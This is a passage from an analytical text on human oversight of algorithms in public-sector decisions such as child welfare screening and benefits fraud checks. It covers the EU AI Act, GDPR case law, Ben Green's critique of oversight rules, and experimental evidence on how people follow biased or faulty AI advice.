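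Two other entries come close to applying. One covers systems that classify emergency calls or decide which to answer first. A tool that analyzed hotline calls to identify children in immediate danger might qualify, but the Colorado models do not use the call. The other covers assessments of a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. This entry fits VioGén well, but it is listed under law enforcement, and a child welfare agency is usually not a police authority.

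| Use | Likely position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit claims for a fraud check by an official | High-risk |
| Deciding who gets limited home-care hours first | High-risk |
| Police assessment of a victim's risk | High-risk, if the tool counts as AI |
| Score used to decide whether to investigate a family | Unclear, probably outside |
| Score used to decide which families receive support | Probably high-risk |
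| Summary of a benefits interview, checked by the official who was present | Listed, but exempt |

The first row describes the Dutch childcare benefit model. The condition in the third row matters because VioGén adds up points from a form, and simple software may not meet the Act's definition of AI. Robodebt, which divided annual pay by 26, almost certainly would not meet it, so the Act's oversight duties would not have protected the people it harmed.

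None of this is settled. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to a companion chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission could also add child protection to the list later.

The last row's exemption from the high-risk oversight duties is worrying because it relies on a human check that may not happen. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, exempts software that summarises a conversation about benefits if the official was present and "is able to check the summary". It also exempts summaries of medical reports if the official must review the relevant information before deciding. But some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study only skimmed their drafts, even though they were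 able to check them.

The exemptions could not apply to a risk score for a child, because they exclude systems that profile people. So if child protection scoring is on the list at all, it is high-risk.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Agencies have often assumed that Article 22 does not apply to them as long as an official makes the final decision.

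The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

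The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing and the lender could have said it did not know how the score worked. Dutch benefits officials were in a similar position to the lender when they received files without learning why the model had selected them.

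But the ruling depends on how banks used the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The ruling gives no percentage above which staff draw too strongly on a score.

In Allegheny County's early figures, screeners investigated 61 percent of flagged reports, well short of almost all. Poland's job centres changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, so a court could plausibly treat those profiles as decisions. The comparison is imperfect because an official may agree with a score without relying on it. SCHUFA also involved two separate companies, whereas a county often calculates and uses its own score. The court's worry about missing explanations may therefore matter less there.

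A test based on influence can also reward bad oversight. Staff who overrule three in ten recommendations at random would pass, because they don't follow the system in almost all cases. But if the system is usually right, they add more errors than they remove.

An Austrian case shows how much a court may infer from the fact that a person can override an algorithm. The public employment service, AMS, had developed an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' prospects. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it, and that December a court lifted the ban. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the European ruling in SCHUFA. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) analyse the two rulings together.

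On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found advisers kept full authority over the decision and could override the algorithm using additional information. Polish clerks formally had the same authority. The ruling was of little use to AMS because, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports, the agency had already had to delete the data.

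### Encouragement in the United States

No federal law imposes an equivalent of Article 14 on American child welfare agencies. The issue brief that ACF published on 5 March 2026 instead encourages them to use predictive risk models for much more than hotline calls. It suggests that models could help agencies supervise open investigations, assign staff, recruit foster carers and match them with children.

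The brief followed a meeting with interested organisations in December 2025. It cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the tools could improve child safety, save time and reduce disparities. The trials in Larimer and Northampton counties support the safety claim, but they measured average outcomes, not whether staff caught faulty scores.

ACF says its pilot grants can pay for safeguards such as staff training, quality assurance, community involvement and evaluation. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that supports the brief, recommends independent evaluations and human review of every decision. It also advises states to judge a tool by outcomes such as repeat maltreatment rather than by the quality of the model. This advice is sensible, but a state could follow all of it without learning whether the reviewers correct any errors.

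Critics of the push have mostly raised other concerns. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) mentions surveillance and bias, and a speaker quoted in Children's Rights' *Data and Automation in the Family Policing System* warned of "extreme hype". The European approach gives families more legal protection on paper, but the main practical difference is small for now, and neither system requires an agency to show that its oversight works.

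### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks oversight rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

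Green begins by noting that these policies all let agencies use imperfect algorithms in serious decisions because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. The protection therefore depends on how well that person can tell good advice from bad.

The next premise is that people mostly lack this ability. Green cites studies in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice or responded to advice in racially biased ways. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people recruited online made predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with an algorithm's help. They could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm based on how well it performed.

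If both premises hold, an oversight rule offers false reassurance. An agency can answer complaints about a flawed tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so keep using a tool it could not justify on its merits. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter making a similar criticism: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

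Finally, Green argues that the rules move blame from those who chose and built the system to the front-line worker who failed to correct it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The second premise, that people mostly cannot correct algorithms, is the weakest and is too broad. Allegheny's screeners investigated many families whose scores were too low, and Larimer County's teams with scores did at least as well as the algorithm would probably have done alone. But neither case shows that staff recognised faulty scores, and Douglas County's teams never questioned a score that matched their own decision. The narrower claim that an agency should not assume its staff can correct algorithms is well supported, and it is enough for much of Green's argument.

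The claim about false reassurance also looks strong, because in the Austrian ruling the power to override the algorithm helped make it lawful. The evidence on blame is more mixed. As with VioGén, people may be blamed for overruling the recommendation, which would make them less willing to do so.

### Replies to Green

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in algorithmic decision systems can have several jobs besides correcting errors. A person can explain a decision to a family, treat them with respect, take responsibility, or slow the process down. A caseworker who never improved the accuracy of a score might still be worth having for these reasons. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it does little to defend Article 14, whose stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and rights.

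Johann Laux accepts that overseers will fail and asks how to design institutions that allow for this. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes, among other things, that overseers justify their decisions, decide in groups and serve limited terms. Larimer County's teams already decided by unanimous agreement, but nobody has tested whether this made them better at catching errors.

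Green proposes a two-stage remedy. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as an improvement on the Act.

Under Article 27 of the Act, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before they first use the system. The Act doesn't require them to test those measures on staff.

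A fair objection to Green is that agencies never had to prove that unaided caseworkers decide well. If only new tools have to be proven, an agency might keep a worse method simply because it is older. The remedy would be to compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't, as the American trials did, and to test separately how staff handle wrong scores.

A vote to secure public approval would force an agency to answer objections like those from Allegheny's discussion groups, but it could not show whether reviewers catch errors.

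### Experiments on biased advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested two ways officials might misuse advice in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants in the Netherlands made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. Some saw a prediction from an algorithm, and others an equivalent one from a human expert.

In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result was the same in the second, with 904 people, which also tested "selective adherence", or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants followed negative predictions more readily when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, but whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference.

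The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. The research therefore does not prove that Dutch officials follow algorithms selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That could be right, but they did not test any civil servants before the scandal, so officials might always have behaved differently from the earlier participants.

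These results do not rule out automation bias, because people can over-rely on machines and human experts equally. But the results suggest a gap in Article 14, which addresses overseers' tendency to trust machines but not their tendency to accept advice that confirms a prejudice.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports less reassuring results from an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair.

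Participants were equally likely to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the first. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

This is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to remove bias. The task may be impossible, because each recommendation to hire a man may look reasonable on its own and the discrimination may be visible only across hundreds of them. Choosing a fairer system worked better than asking people to correct a biased one.

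In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues found an even larger effect with 528 people who screened job applications. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little evidence that any one recommendation was wrong. The result shows how much advice can influence people when the evidence on file is inconclusive, as it often is in child protection.

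### People and AI together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The measure was Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average performance together − average performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation

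Across 370 results, g was −0.23 (95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small but statistically significant loss. If performance followed a bell curve, the average combination would do about as well as the 41st percentile of the better party working alone.

In the same experiments, however, human-AI combinations did considerably better than unaided people (g = 0.64). An agency that gives its staff a good tool can therefore expect better decisions on average, even if they sometimes overrule the tool when it is right. Green's critics and supporters can both cite the meta-analysis, depending on which comparison they choose.

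Who does better alone also matters:

| Comparison with the better party alone | Average g |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creative tasks, such as writing | 0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from far fewer results and is not clearly different from zero. The first two rows suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI. Nobody can say which row applies to hotline screening, because the model predicts a different kind of risk from the one staff assess.

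The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly involve weaker AI than agencies can buy now. The second row suggests that human review will reduce accuracy more often if AI surpasses people at more tasks. This inference applies best to tasks with a clear right answer, and less to a logistic regression whose inputs exclude the allegation.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues studied why reviewers miss errors by randomly varying the conditions under which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. If extra effort has the same effect in an agency, Allegheny's requirement to give written reasons for an override could discourage useful overrides as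 well as careless ones.

### From invented cases to working agencies

Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the extra work of correcting an error, because researchers control everything else. They are much less reliable for estimating how often a caseworker will catch a mistake.

Mistakes may be rarer at work than in experiments, which probably makes people look more vigilant in experiments than they would be at work. If 1 recommendation in 50 were wrong, about two thirds of participants reviewing 20 cases would see no errors, so researchers usually include many more. Participants may become suspicious after noticing the first few, whereas a caseworker may see months of sound recommendations before a bad one.

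Other differences have the opposite effect. Online participants have no training in child protection, no case file and no colleague who remembers the family. They may lose a small bonus for a wrong answer, while a screener who closes the wrong report may have to live with a child's death. That risk gives screeners a reason to look more carefully, but also a reason to investigate whenever the score is high. Experiments also seldom include a supervisor who counts overrides, a pressure that changed what staff did in Allegheny.

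The Joint Research Centre's study is more informative than most because it used professionals, but it tested hiring and lending decisions, which differ from decisions about protecting a child. The Dutch experiments are another reason for caution, because a pattern found in one sample was absent from the next, and the researchers' best explanation for the change was a news event.

An agency could learn more by running its own experiment on closed cases, where a false score cannot harm a child. It could plant data errors in 100 of 1,000 cases, give staff the usual files and 15 minutes per case, and record what they do. This would take a team about 250 hours. If staff caught 70 of the errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share caught would run from about 61 to 79 percent, ignoring differences between teams.

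Even catching 70 percent of the errors might not be good enough. If the same staff also overruled 90 of the 900 correct recommendations, the final decisions would include 120 mistakes (30 missed and 90 new), compared with 100 for the system alone. The agency would then have to decide whether the 70 errors staff caught were serious enough to justify the 90 they added.
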